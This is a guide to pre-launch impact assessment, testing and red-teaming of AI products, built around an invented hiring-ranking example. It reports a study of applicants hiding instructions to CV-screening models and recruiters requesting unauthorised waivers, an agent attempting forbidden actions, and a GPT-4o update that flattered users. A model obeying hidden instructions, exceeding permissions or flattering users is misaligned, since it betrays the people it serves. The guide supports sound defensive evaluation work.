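That is a large effect on a group that checklists often fail to reach. But the researchers designed the stories to be severe and surprising, so they may draw attention away from harms that are more likely but less dramatic. The stories also can't give an employee the authority to delay a launch.

### Widening a team's thinking or replacing it

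Farsight's users named more harms even after they stopped using it, which is the best evidence that such software widens people's thinking. In the workshops, too, fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. Teams mostly used it when they ran out of ideas or time.

An early version of the workshop assistant offered ideas without being asked, and participants found it intrusive, even patronising. In the final version, participants controlled when it offered ideas. Several wanted to develop their own ideas first, and one worried that suggestions would steer the team away from ideas it might otherwise have had. Another admitted that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". Product teams often work under such pressure, so the software may be most likely to replace their thinking when they have the least time to check its suggestions.

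Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks people thought of themselves tended to be broader and longer-term, whereas those the AI suggested mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. Developers already concentrate on such technical faults in their model cards. A team that relied on similar software could therefore list more risks but still miss the kinds it already overlooked. If many companies used the same software, they might all overlook the same harms.

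This is a good reason for a team to write its own list before it sees any suggestions. Working in this order takes little extra effort and leaves a record of what people thought of by themselves. The team can then use the software to look for gaps, and people who know the product's users can judge which suggestions matter.

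## Assessing a product's likely harms before launch

An impact assessment is a structured written examination of whom a planned product could affect, how, and what the team will do about it. A list of harms, whether people or software wrote it, is only part of one. A thorough assessment has seven steps:

1. State what the product is for, and compare it with other ways of achieving the same thing, including not building it.
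2. List the users and everyone else the product could affect.
3. List the intended uses, the likely misuses and the ways the product could fail.
4. Trace each of these to a harm to particular people.
5. Rate each harm by its severity, likelihood, scale and reversibility.
6. Choose a change to the product for each serious harm.
7. Name the person who may stop the project, and the findings that would lead them to do so.

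The example below, including its figures, is invented. A software company plans a product that ranks job applicants and drafts rejection emails. It expects to sell the product to 200 employers, who together receive 100,000 applications a year.

### Deciding what to build

"Ranking applicants" describes a feature rather than a purpose. The employers want to fill vacancies with people who can do the job, without reading hundreds of applications for each one. They could do this in several ways.

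In the 1980s the British engineer Stuart Pugh popularised a method for comparing early design concepts. A team chooses one concept as the baseline and marks each of the others as better (+), worse (−) or the same (S) on every criterion. Here the baseline is to build nothing, so recruiters keep reading applications in order of arrival until they have enough good candidates.

| Criterion | Rank all applicants | Check stated requirements only | Sort and acknowledge applications |
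|---|---|---|---|
| Saves recruiters time | + | + | + |
| Gives late applicants a chance | + | + | S |
| Treats disabled applicants equally | − | S | S |
| Gives true reasons for rejection | − | + | S |
| Is hard to turn against existing staff | − | S | S |

Counting the pluses and minuses is only a rough guide, because some criteria matter more than others. The method is most useful for improving a concept, since each minus is a reason to look for a feature to borrow from a rival concept. It also costs little at this stage. Tantalaki and colleagues point out that opportunities for fundamental changes narrow as development advances and a company commits resources.

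Checking requirements does best in this comparison. But suppose most vacancies attract far more qualified people than an employer can interview, so a check would not shorten the list of applicants enough. The company therefore decides to build the ranking product, and the rest of the assessment must address that product's three minuses.

### From people and uses to harms

Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* describes harms modelling. A product team lists its customers and the other people the product affects, then asks what each group values, how the product should benefit them and how it could harm them. The list should include bystanders and marginalised groups as well as the people who pay for, build and use the product.

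For the hiring product, the customers are employers and the users are recruiters. Applicants are the most obvious people affected. The product also affects the employers' existing staff, who are easy to forget because they are not applicants.

Microsoft also suggests sentence patterns for stating what harm a particular use of a feature could cause, and to whom. The table applies these patterns to the hiring product.

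| Microsoft's category | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | If an employer uses the ranking to decide whose application to read, a blind applicant could lose the chance of an interview |
| Unintended use | If a manager uses the ranking to compare existing staff, an employee could lose their job |
| System error | If the software cannot read a scanned CV, a qualified applicant could end up at the bottom of the list |
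| Misuse | A fraudster could advertise a false vacancy to collect applicants' personal details |

Microsoft reserves the word "misuse" for malicious actors. In the wider sense, the manager misuses the product too, with or without malice.

These sentences are more useful than a general warning about bias, but the team still has to work out how each harm would come about.

A product can discriminate against disabled people through a proxy, without recording who is disabled. For example, a company wants to identify motivated job applicants, so its product records how long each person takes to complete the online form. In past data, people who finished quickly were slightly more likely to accept a job offer. But many blind applicants use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud, which makes the form take longer to complete. The product marks these applicants down although they are just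 as motivated as the others.

The company promises employers a shorter time between advertising a job and filling it, and it tunes the product to achieve this. The product learns to favour people who can start at once. It closes the list as soon as it has ten strong candidates and immediately rejects everyone else. Someone who applies in the second week of a two-week advertisement, after the list has closed, is never considered, and the rejection email gives a plausible reason that no recruiter had in mind. The product is working as built, and a faster version would treat more people this way. This is ethical misalignment, because the employer's interest in speed conflicts with the applicants' interest in proper consideration and an honest answer.

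**Misuse by a manager.** Software engineers describe ordinary uses of a system in "use cases", which set out step by step how someone achieves a goal with it. In 2000 the Norwegian researchers Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed adding misuse cases, which describe a sequence of actions that the system should prevent. One for the hiring product might read:

- **Who:** a manager who has to cut five of 30 jobs.
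- **Goal:** a quick choice that looks objective.
- **Steps:** the manager creates a vacancy for the team's own job, uploads the staff's old CVs, and dismisses the five people with the lowest ranks.
- **Harm:** people lose their jobs because of CVs that leave out the years of work the manager has seen them do.
- **Obstacle:** the product accepts applications only from applicants' own accounts.

The team then considers how the manager might get round the obstacle, perhaps by telling all 30 people to reapply for their own jobs, as some employers do during a reorganisation. To counter this, the product could alert the personnel department when many applicants for a vacancy already work for the employer. The team could keep adding safeguards indefinitely, but each one costs money and inconveniences honest customers, so the team needs some idea of how serious each harm is.

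### Rating the harms

Suppose that recruiters read only the top half of each list, and that 5,000 of the 100,000 applications come from people who use screen readers or similar aids. The timer reduces their chance of reaching the top half from 50 to 10 per cent. The number of applications that recruiters would otherwise have read is:

5,000 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 2,000 a year

Suppose also that a manager at one in 50 employers uses the product each year to choose five people for dismissal:

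200 × 1/50 × 5 = 20 people a year

| Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Scale in a year | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The timer pushes disabled applicants down the list | High | Almost certain | 2,000 applications | Rarely, because the applicant does not know about it and someone else gets the job |
| The list closes before everyone has applied | Medium | Almost certain | 30,000 applications | Yes, until the employer fills the vacancy |
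| A manager uses the ranking to dismiss staff | Very high | Low at any one employer | 20 people | Sometimes, after a long legal dispute |

Multiplying severity by likelihood, each rated from 1 to 4, gives a very severe but unlikely harm (4 × 1) the same score as a trivial but near-certain one (1 × 4). Ranking the harms by scale alone would put the dismissals last, although they may do the most damage to each person affected.

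*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which advises researchers with EU funding, presents a more cautious method. The method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). It uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights, so good protection of privacy cannot offset discrimination. The drawback is that teams have no formula for weighing a few grave harms against many smaller ones. They have to give reasons instead, which other people can at least examine.

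Some of the figures behind the ratings are guesses that the team can check. For example, a dozen people who use screen readers could try the form in an afternoon. The team can't observe how many managers will misuse the product before it launches, but personnel officers could say whether the imagined misuse is believable.

### Changing the design

Each finding calls for a different change, and none of the changes removes the risk entirely.

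| Finding | Design change | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The timer is a proxy for disability | Stop recording the time, and rank applicants on the job's stated requirements and a short work sample | The work sample may itself be hard to complete with a screen reader |
| The speed target conflicts with applicants' interests | Keep the list open until the closing date, judge the product by how well recruits do the job, and send only reasons that a recruiter has approved | Employers fill vacancies more slowly |
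| A manager can rank staff for dismissal | Remove bulk uploads, forbid this use in the contract, and alert the personnel department when many applicants are existing staff | The personnel department may approve of what the manager is doing |

The second change also affects the company's business, because speed was the main selling point. An engineer who found the problem would not have the authority to drop the promise of speed. The assessment therefore has to name someone who does, and who can stop the project if necessary. A head of sales whose bonus depends on the launch date would be a poor choice.

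The company should also write down in advance what would stop the launch. It might decide not to sell the product if applicants who use screen readers still reach the top half less often than equally qualified applicants who don't. It can establish this only by measuring the finished product. If it sets the standard after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose one that the product already meets.

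### What people outside the team can add

A blind applicant could have told the company about the timer within minutes of opening the form. A trade union official would probably know that employers sometimes make staff reapply for their jobs. People like these know things about their own lives and workplaces that are hard to find in a model's training data or a team's discussions.

The company has to look for them deliberately. If 5 per cent of applicants use screen readers and the company invites 12 applicants at random, the chance that none of them uses one is:

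0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, or 54 per cent

Tantalaki and colleagues developed ECHO, a method for collecting outside judgements early. They wrote short scenarios in which a biased AI system affects someone, and asked people to choose up to two likely harms from a list. They tried it on medical diagnosis and hiring with 251 students at two European universities, most of whom studied computer science or similar subjects. They also put the same questions to ChatGPT-4.

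In the hiring scenarios, 72 per cent of respondents said the applicant would lose an opportunity when a company had checked its system on unrepresentative data. Respondents also identified less obvious harms. Half said the system would demean the applicant's social group when it relied on a poor proxy, and 56 per cent thought its developer would lose agency or control when an employer used it in a setting it was not designed for.

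This is weak evidence about what affected people would contribute. The students had heard a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, and Tantalaki and colleagues did not compare the students' answers with those of experts or rejected applicants. Each scenario received about 16 answers on average. One association that passed the study's statistical screen, between unrepresentative training data and technology-facilitated violence against developers, rests on about two people's answers. In hiring, none of the overall tests for differences between types of bias met the usual 5 per cent threshold. The researchers used 10 per cent instead and called the results exploratory.

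ECHO also shows that the harms participants identify depend heavily on which affected groups are listed. GPT-4 proposed the groups, and the researchers cut them to four for each field. For hiring, these were applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, developers and the company. The list omits existing staff, so even a thousand participants might not have thought of the manager who ranks staff for dismissal.

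Participation can be tokenism. The American planner Sherry Arnstein made this criticism of city governments in 1969, arguing that consultation is a sham if people have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. If the hiring company invited blind applicants to comment after it had finished the form, and then changed nothing, it could still advertise that it had consulted them. Asking people early and answering each objection in writing would help. The strongest protection is to give outsiders some power, such as the right to delay a launch until the named decision-maker has replied to them. Even then, one blind person cannot speak for all blind applicants.

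Another objection is cost. If the company paid 12 people £150 each for half a day, it would spend £1,800 plus its staff's time. That is little for a company with 200 business customers but could be a lot for two people building a free app. Taking part is also a burden, especially if many companies approach the same few disability organisations. It makes sense to spend more on participation for a product that can cause people to lose their jobs than for one that recommends films.

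### A trial of three assessment forms

Most organisations carry out an assessment by filling in a form. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested three well-known forms, from Microsoft, Canada's Treasury Board and a council of US government technology officials. In March 2023, 38 university students worked through them in teams of three or four during one 80-minute online class. Each student played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Half the teams assessed a lifelike video chatbot for general use, and the others assessed the same technology as a job interviewer.

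The students answered questions before and after. Half of them changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Afterward, several named harms to people who would never use it, such as workers who might lose their jobs. Nobody had listed such harms before. More students proposed remedies than before, such as a way to check whether a recording was real.

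The harms students noticed depended on which form they used. Five students who used Microsoft's form added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody else did. Several who used the American form became concerned about children. In both cases, the form had asked about that subject. A good form can therefore remind a team of a harm, but the team may also treat the form as a complete list.

The students' average concern about such technology rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. Of the 19 whose rating changed, 15 became more concerned. If each had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. But teammates influenced one another, which makes the result less certain. Also, no group discussed the products without a form, so some of the effect may have come from the discussion.

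The students found important gaps in all three forms:

- **Missing harms.** One student said the Canadian form never made the team think about accessibility or about which groups the product might harm most. Canada has since added questions on accessibility. Another said Microsoft's form neglected issues beyond privacy and non-discrimination.
- **Vague remedies.** Students found Microsoft's form good at identifying harms but of little help in dealing with them.
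- **Unclear scores.** The Canadian form calculates a score that determines which precautions an agency must take, but several students could not tell how their answers had produced it.
- **General-purpose products.** All three forms worked badly for the general chatbot, because the teams could not say what people would use it for.

Some of these complaints may stem from the exercise itself, since the students knew little about their imaginary products. But Johnson and Heidari think real teams would have similar trouble early on, before they have chosen a model or data.

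There is still little evidence about assessment forms from real organisations. The 2026 workshops by Govers and colleagues tested an AI assistant for brainstorming about harms rather than a form. The European Commission has asked organisations to try its new draft form on their own systems, which should at least show whether they can complete it.

### Which laws require an assessment

The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. They must do so from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026). The assessment must cover how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. Deployers must send the results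 to a regulator and update the assessment when any of this changes.

The European Commission's *Article 27* page shows that the duty to carry out an assessment applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A city council that bought the invented hiring product would have to do an assessment, but a supermarket chain apparently would not. The same recital suggests involving representatives of affected groups but does not require it.

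The EU has postponed both this duty and its rules for high-risk systems. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason, the European Parliament explains, was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. The Commission published a draft of the official form on 16 November and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027.

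An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may cover the supermarket. Since 2018 it has required organisations to carry out an assessment before using personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. An organisation must consult the data protection authority before going ahead if the risk would remain high despite its precautions. The law firm Freshfields notes that this older assessment focuses on risks related to personal data, whereas the new one covers a wider range of rights, such as freedom of expression and access to justice.

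Colorado, by contrast, has dropped its plan to require annual impact assessments. In May 2026, before its 2024 AI law had taken effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law that omits the requirement, after critics argued that the original duties would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado deployers must instead tell people when software materially influences important decisions about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the deployer must also give the person a plain-language description of the software's role, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The person can then ask to correct false data and to have a human review the decision. These rights help applicants after a rejection,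 but they would do little for a blind applicant marked down by the timer unless the description mentioned it.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires developers to tell deployers about "known harmful or inappropriate uses". If the invented company had written its misuse case, it would have to warn employers against ranking staff for dismissal. A company that never considered that use might have nothing to disclose, so the law does little to encourage developers to look for harmful uses.

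Businesses have objected even to these lighter duties. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had published no estimate of compliance costs. He asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties.

Canadian federal agencies must complete the Treasury Board's form for AI systems they propose, and California's privacy regulations include risk assessments. California will also let people opt out of some fully automated decisions from January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes an exception for hiring software that only assesses whether someone can do the job, provided that it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Employers that want to rely on this exception have a good reason to check whether their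 software meets those conditions.

### Why assessments become paperwork

Critics of impact assessments argue that organisations learn to produce the document without changing the product, and two cases support this view. One team in Nahar and colleagues' study filled in templates only for its clients' benefit, and X's risk reports left out Grok. One student in the classroom trial pointed out that questions on the Canadian form were often only about whether an agency had a procedure for a problem, not whether the procedure was any good.

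Since 1970 a US law has required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort, the Supreme Court held that this law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." An agency could therefore describe serious damage accurately and still approve the project. The EU's new duty has the same weakness, since Article 27 does not forbid a deployer from going ahead after a bad result.

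Requiring companies to assess likely harms can still have some effect, because it creates a record that regulators and journalists can use. A company that has written down a danger cannot easily claim later that nobody could have foreseen it. But this also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, or to have lawyers run the assessment so that it stays confidential. Colorado's abandoned law offered companies some protection from enforcement if they carried out assessments, which would have encouraged more assessments but not necessarily good ones.

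An assessment is more likely to change a decision if it happens before the company has spent most of its money and promised customers a launch date. Because a team often cannot answer detailed questions that early, it can assess the product twice. The hiring company could compare concepts and affected people before it writes any code, then return to the ratings once it has chosen its data and model.

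The findings should also lead to requirements that the team cannot quietly waive. Canada's form links each level of impact to precautions that an agency must take. A company can similarly set a written condition for launch and name a person with the power to enforce it. A review by someone outside the team also helps, because a reader with no stake in the launch is more likely to notice that a remedy has been promised but not carried out. Several students in the classroom trial said they wanted this kind of supervision.

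An organisation can also check whether its assessments affect its decisions by counting how many led it to change, delay or abandon a product. If none of 50 assessments did, it is more likely that nobody with the power to change the products was reading the assessments than that all 50 products were harmless.

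## Testing a product and deciding whether to launch it

A team uses an impact assessment to identify harms a product might cause, then tests the product to find out which of them it does cause. In the hiring example, the launch depends on whether applicants who use screen readers reach the top half of the list as often as other applicants. To test this, the company has to decide how many people to include and how large a gap would stop the launch.

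### Setting a pass mark

Suppose the company recruits 310 qualified people who use screen readers and 310 who don't. It will launch the product only if the results rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a disadvantage of more than ten percentage points for screen-reader users. If the product treats the two groups equally and half of each reach the top half, it has about an 80 per cent chance of passing.

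If a product passes unless the gap is statistically significant, the company could improve its chances of passing a bad product by testing fewer people, which also costs less. Suppose that 30 per cent of screen-reader users reach the top half, compared with 50 per cent of other applicants. With 12 people in each group, a standard significance test would miss this gap more than 80 per cent of the time.

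Repeated testing causes a similar problem. A product with a true gap of ten points has a 5 per cent chance of passing the larger test once, but a 23 per cent chance of passing at least one of five attempts. The company should therefore record every attempt and use new participants after each fix.

### Averages that hide a failing group

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a product's performance separately for each group instead of as one average. A company might also check how often the product correctly classifies qualified job applicants as qualified.

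| Applicants | Tested | Recognised as qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't use a screen reader | 950 | 900 | 95% |
| Use a screen reader | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |

This product would pass if the average only had to reach 90 per cent. The separate figures show that it fails screen-reader users, because even with only 50 of them tested, the true share it recognises is probably between 45 and 74 per cent. If the company had tested five and the product had recognised three, the true share could have been from about 15 to 95 per cent. The result for a group that small is "too few to judge" rather than a pass or a fail.

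Averages can also hide failures in particular jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics had scored for 156 employers, based on how applicants played online games. Overall, pymetrics's models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

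The researchers then tested each position separately. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions. pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

The 10.6 per cent figure is corrected for the number of positions tested, because some would show adverse impact by chance. Without that correction, it is 17.6 per cent. The researchers expect the real amount of adverse impact to be higher, because about 60 per cent of applicants had not stated their race and they left out positions where fewer than 30 had.

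A test of one position also cannot show whether the same people are rejected for every position they apply for. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were not recommended for any, a higher share than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Some of these people may have suited few of the jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the games predict good work.

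### Red teaming for misuse

Ordinary tests show how a product behaves when people use it as expected. In red teaming, people or software try to make it cause harm before others do. A team can start from the misuse cases in its impact assessment and try each one with the access a real person would have. The hiring company's testers might play a manager who wants to rank existing staff, a fraudster with a fake job opening and an applicant who tries to cheat.

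Roy and colleagues tested two such cases on four language models that screened CVs. In one, a recruiter who lacked the authority to waive a job requirement asked the model to waive it. In the other, an applicant hid instructions to the model inside a CV. The models complied with about 65 per cent of the recruiters' requests and 96 per cent of the hidden instructions. When the system clearly separated its rules, each user's permissions and the text of the CV, compliance fell to 1 per cent for the recruiters' requests and below 6 per cent for the hidden instructions, though the improvement varied between models. If 1,000 applicants hid instructions and 5 per cent succeeded, 50 people would still gain an unfair advantage.

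A red team should record attempted harms as well as completed ones. In one set of tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions 82 per cent of the time but completed them only 41 per cent, because outside controls blocked the rest. Counting only completed actions would hide how heavily the product depended on those controls.

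Red teaming can prove that a harm is possible, but it can't show how common the harm will be, because testers try much harder than most users to cause it. Finding no harm doesn't prove that a product is safe either, since the testers may have missed a method that someone else will find.

### Trials with users and long conversations

A ranking's effect also depends on the recruiters who read it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency, therefore distinguishes testing a hiring tool from measuring the results of the whole process around it. The hiring company could give old applications to two groups of recruiters, only one of which has the product, and compare their shortlists. Because the applications are old, no applicant would lose a job because of the trial.

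Some users are at much greater risk than others. For their study of chatbot advice, Kempermann and colleagues asked people with experience in health care or finance to write profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, each covering 14 facts about the person. An AI rater scored the advice on a seven-point safety scale. For medium-vulnerability users, health advice scored about one point lower when the rater had the profile than when it didn't, while financial advice scored about the same. A team can turn such profiles into test cases and set a pass mark for each level of vulnerability, so that good results for most users don't offset bad ones for the most vulnerable.

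Chatbots also need tests that last as long as people's conversations with them. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. A team could simulate a user who returns every day for a month, with the product's memory switched on, and have people judge the whole record. To pass, the chatbot might have to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts as reliably on the thirtieth day as on the first.

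Testing a chatbot with simulated users measures its behaviour but not its effect on people, because a simulated user can't become lonely or dependent. Studying that effect requires volunteers who know the risks, regular checks on their wellbeing and someone qualified to step in.

### Why a good benchmark score does not clear a product

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. A good score is useful evidence about a model, but the product around the model can change the result. Roy and colleagues tested the same four models with and without the protective instructions, and found that whether most hidden commands in CVs worked depended on those instructions. They conclude that readiness for use is a property of the whole configured system.

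An interface that shows only the top ten names makes small ranking errors matter more. Memory can carry a mistake from one conversation into the next. When a model is connected to a tool, a bad response can lead to a harmful action, as it did with Meta's support chatbot. A product can also be safer than its model, for instance if it only lets users choose from a few approved answers.

Some benchmark papers state these limits. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination using invented people, describes itself as a pre-deployment screen, not a compliance audit. An audit would calculate selection rates from a deployer's real applicants, borrowers or patients. Because of the same limits, a company that replaces the model or rewrites its instructions needs to repeat its tests.

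### Would filters have stopped known failures?

Many companies add a filter, a separate program that checks messages and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on conversations that had already gone wrong in public. The researchers, from the AI-testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 incidents and found 68 with enough of the conversation on record. They also wrote a corrected version of each, in which the chatbot behaved properly, to see whether filters would raise false alarms.

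They tested ten filtering systems, and three general-purpose language models that they instructed to act as filters. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Failures flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
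| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a filter | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| GPT-4o, as a filter | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the 68 corrected conversations. The paper's false positive rates differ because they are false alarms as a share of all alarms.

Of the ten filtering systems, LLM Guard caught the most failures, but it also flagged half the harmless versions. More than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information, which a filter cannot detect without access to the facts. Most of the filters also could not track a conversation across several messages.

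The general-purpose models did much better, partly because the researchers gave them the list of hazards they had used to classify the incidents. A company preparing for unknown failures wouldn't have such a well-fitted list. The scoring was also lenient toward filters that read one message at a time. The researchers counted a failure as caught if the filter flagged any message, even the user's, but checked only the chatbot's replies in the corrected versions.

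These systems date from early 2025 or before, and no one appears to have repeated the test with newer filters. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares four filters that developers use to clean training data with three that check a model's messages. Of the 257,210 sentences that none of the first four flagged, the other three each classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. The comparison shows that filters still give different results, but it does not show which are correct or whether any would prevent a real incident.

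A filter written for one product may work better than a general one. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, suspended its chatbot Tessa after it gave weight-loss advice to vulnerable users. Reddy and Reddy (2025) argue in *Preventing Another Tessa* that a simple filter combining banned phrases with a language model could have prevented that advice. They designed the filter knowing what had gone wrong, but the charity could reasonably have foreseen that weight-loss advice would be dangerous for people with eating disorders.

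### What published audits have achieved

Outsiders can pressure a company by testing its product and publishing the results. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested products from the three companies audited in *Gender Shades*. All three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. The difference suggests that naming companies helped, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not tell whether those companies had improved too.

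New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools without an independent bias audit from the past year. Employers must publish a summary showing selection rates by sex and race and, according to NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, notify candidates or employees. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't require audits to cover disability, so an audit could miss a timer that lowers blind applicants' scores.

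Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these documents and by November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These included audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage job applications. The gap doesn't prove that employers broke the law, because the law doesn't cover all such software and employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers theirs.

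The audits they found were often uninformative. Some used invented data, including scores from a random number generator. Others pooled several employers' results, so readers could not tell how any one employer used the tool. And 83 per cent were missing the race or sex of some applicants, which can matter a great deal. Suppose an employer selects 50 per cent of white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, but doesn't know the race of another 50 people. If all 50 were Black and the employer rejected them all:

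selection rate for Black applicants = 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30

ratio = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the missing people across groups in proportion to the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

The city has done little to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* adds that the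 department received only two complaints in two years and the city's helpline correctly directed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls.

Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department now has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decisions a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). No penalty under the law appears to have become public by early December 2026.

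The face-recognition auditors gave every company the same test and published comparable results for each by name. In New York, employers choose and pay their auditors, and the results are scattered across company websites. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive and a standard format. Bommasani and colleagues add that auditors should calculate results separately for each position, which the city's guidance does not address.

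### Making the launch decision

The person named in the impact assessment should decide whether to launch, following rules the company wrote before the tests. For the hiring product, the rules might be:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The product meets every pass mark | Release it to a few employers |
| It misses one and the team knows how to fix the fault | Delay, fix it and test again with new people |
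| The team tested too few people to judge a serious harm | Delay, or remove the feature that could cause it |
| A serious harm remains, or the product is useless without the harmful feature | Cancel |

A manager who overrules a failed test or a tester's warning should have to sign a written explanation. OpenAI overruled its testers when it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and a rule like this would at least have made someone responsible for that choice.

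A limited release can begin without affecting anyone. For example, a hiring product ranks applicants at five employers, but recruiters don't see the rankings, and the company compares those rankings with the recruiters' own choices. Recruiters then start using the product, and the company adds more employers only if the results stay within set limits.

A release to five employers can't replace the earlier tests. If 100,000 applications a year were spread evenly over 200 employers, five employers would receive about 2,500, with about 125 of them from people who use screen readers. Even a year of data would include fewer than half the 310 people the company needed for its test.

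After launch, the company has to keep measuring results for each group and job, and watch for uses it didn't plan. It also needs to give people who are affected by the product but don't use it a way to complain, such as a contact address in every rejection email. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety, because people can't complain about software they don't know about.

The company should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the product and what would replace it. Tessa's withdrawal was harder on users because the charity was also closing its staffed helpline. Withdrawing the hiring product would be easier because recruiters could go back to reading applications themselves, but the employers would need to reconsider people the product had wrongly rejected.

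Of the public failures that Le Jeune and colleagues studied, 69 per cent led to no change in the product, 19 per cent to a fix and 12 per cent to a shutdown. Because a promised fix may not arrive, Popchanovska and colleagues separate changes that companies have made from those they have only announced. They class OpenAI's promises after Adam Raine's death, such as stronger protections for teenagers, as only announced.

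### How Adobe describes its own process

Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* describes how the company prepared Firefly, its image generator. Several teams, including legal and safety staff, tried harmful prompts and used the type, frequency and severity of the results to decide what to fix first. They blocked slurs and words that sexualise children, but tried not to block ordinary violent words such as "zombie". They also interviewed creative workers from marginalised groups and put a button for reporting harmful or biased images next to the results.

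Public feedback revealed some problems. For example, people complained on social media that the prompt "drag queen" did not reliably produce pictures. In response, Adobe built a set of test prompts about gender identity and used it to train the model. The case shows that a safeguard can cause harm if it keeps a group out of the pictures.

Adobe says its teams assessed more than 25,000 prompts, 50,000 images and 3,700 pieces of feedback. This is the company's own account, and it omits the pass marks, the rate of harmful images before and after the changes, and who could have stopped the launch. So outsiders can learn from the methods but can't judge how well they worked.

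### Can companies learn only by launching?

Some harms are very hard to find before launch. Suppose an image generator produces a certain kind of abusive picture once in 100,000 images. A test of 50,000 images would miss it about 61 per cent of the time, but a service that makes a million images a day would produce about ten such pictures daily. People also invent uses that no tester thought of, and emotional dependence may take months to develop. A company that waited until it had found every harm would never launch its product, and people would lose the benefits.

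The objection is that the public then suffers the harm from testing while the company keeps the profit. Volunteers in a medical trial know they are taking part, can leave, and are protected by rules for stopping the trial if it goes badly. A job applicant may not know software ranked them, and a woman whose photograph a stranger alters did not agree to take part.

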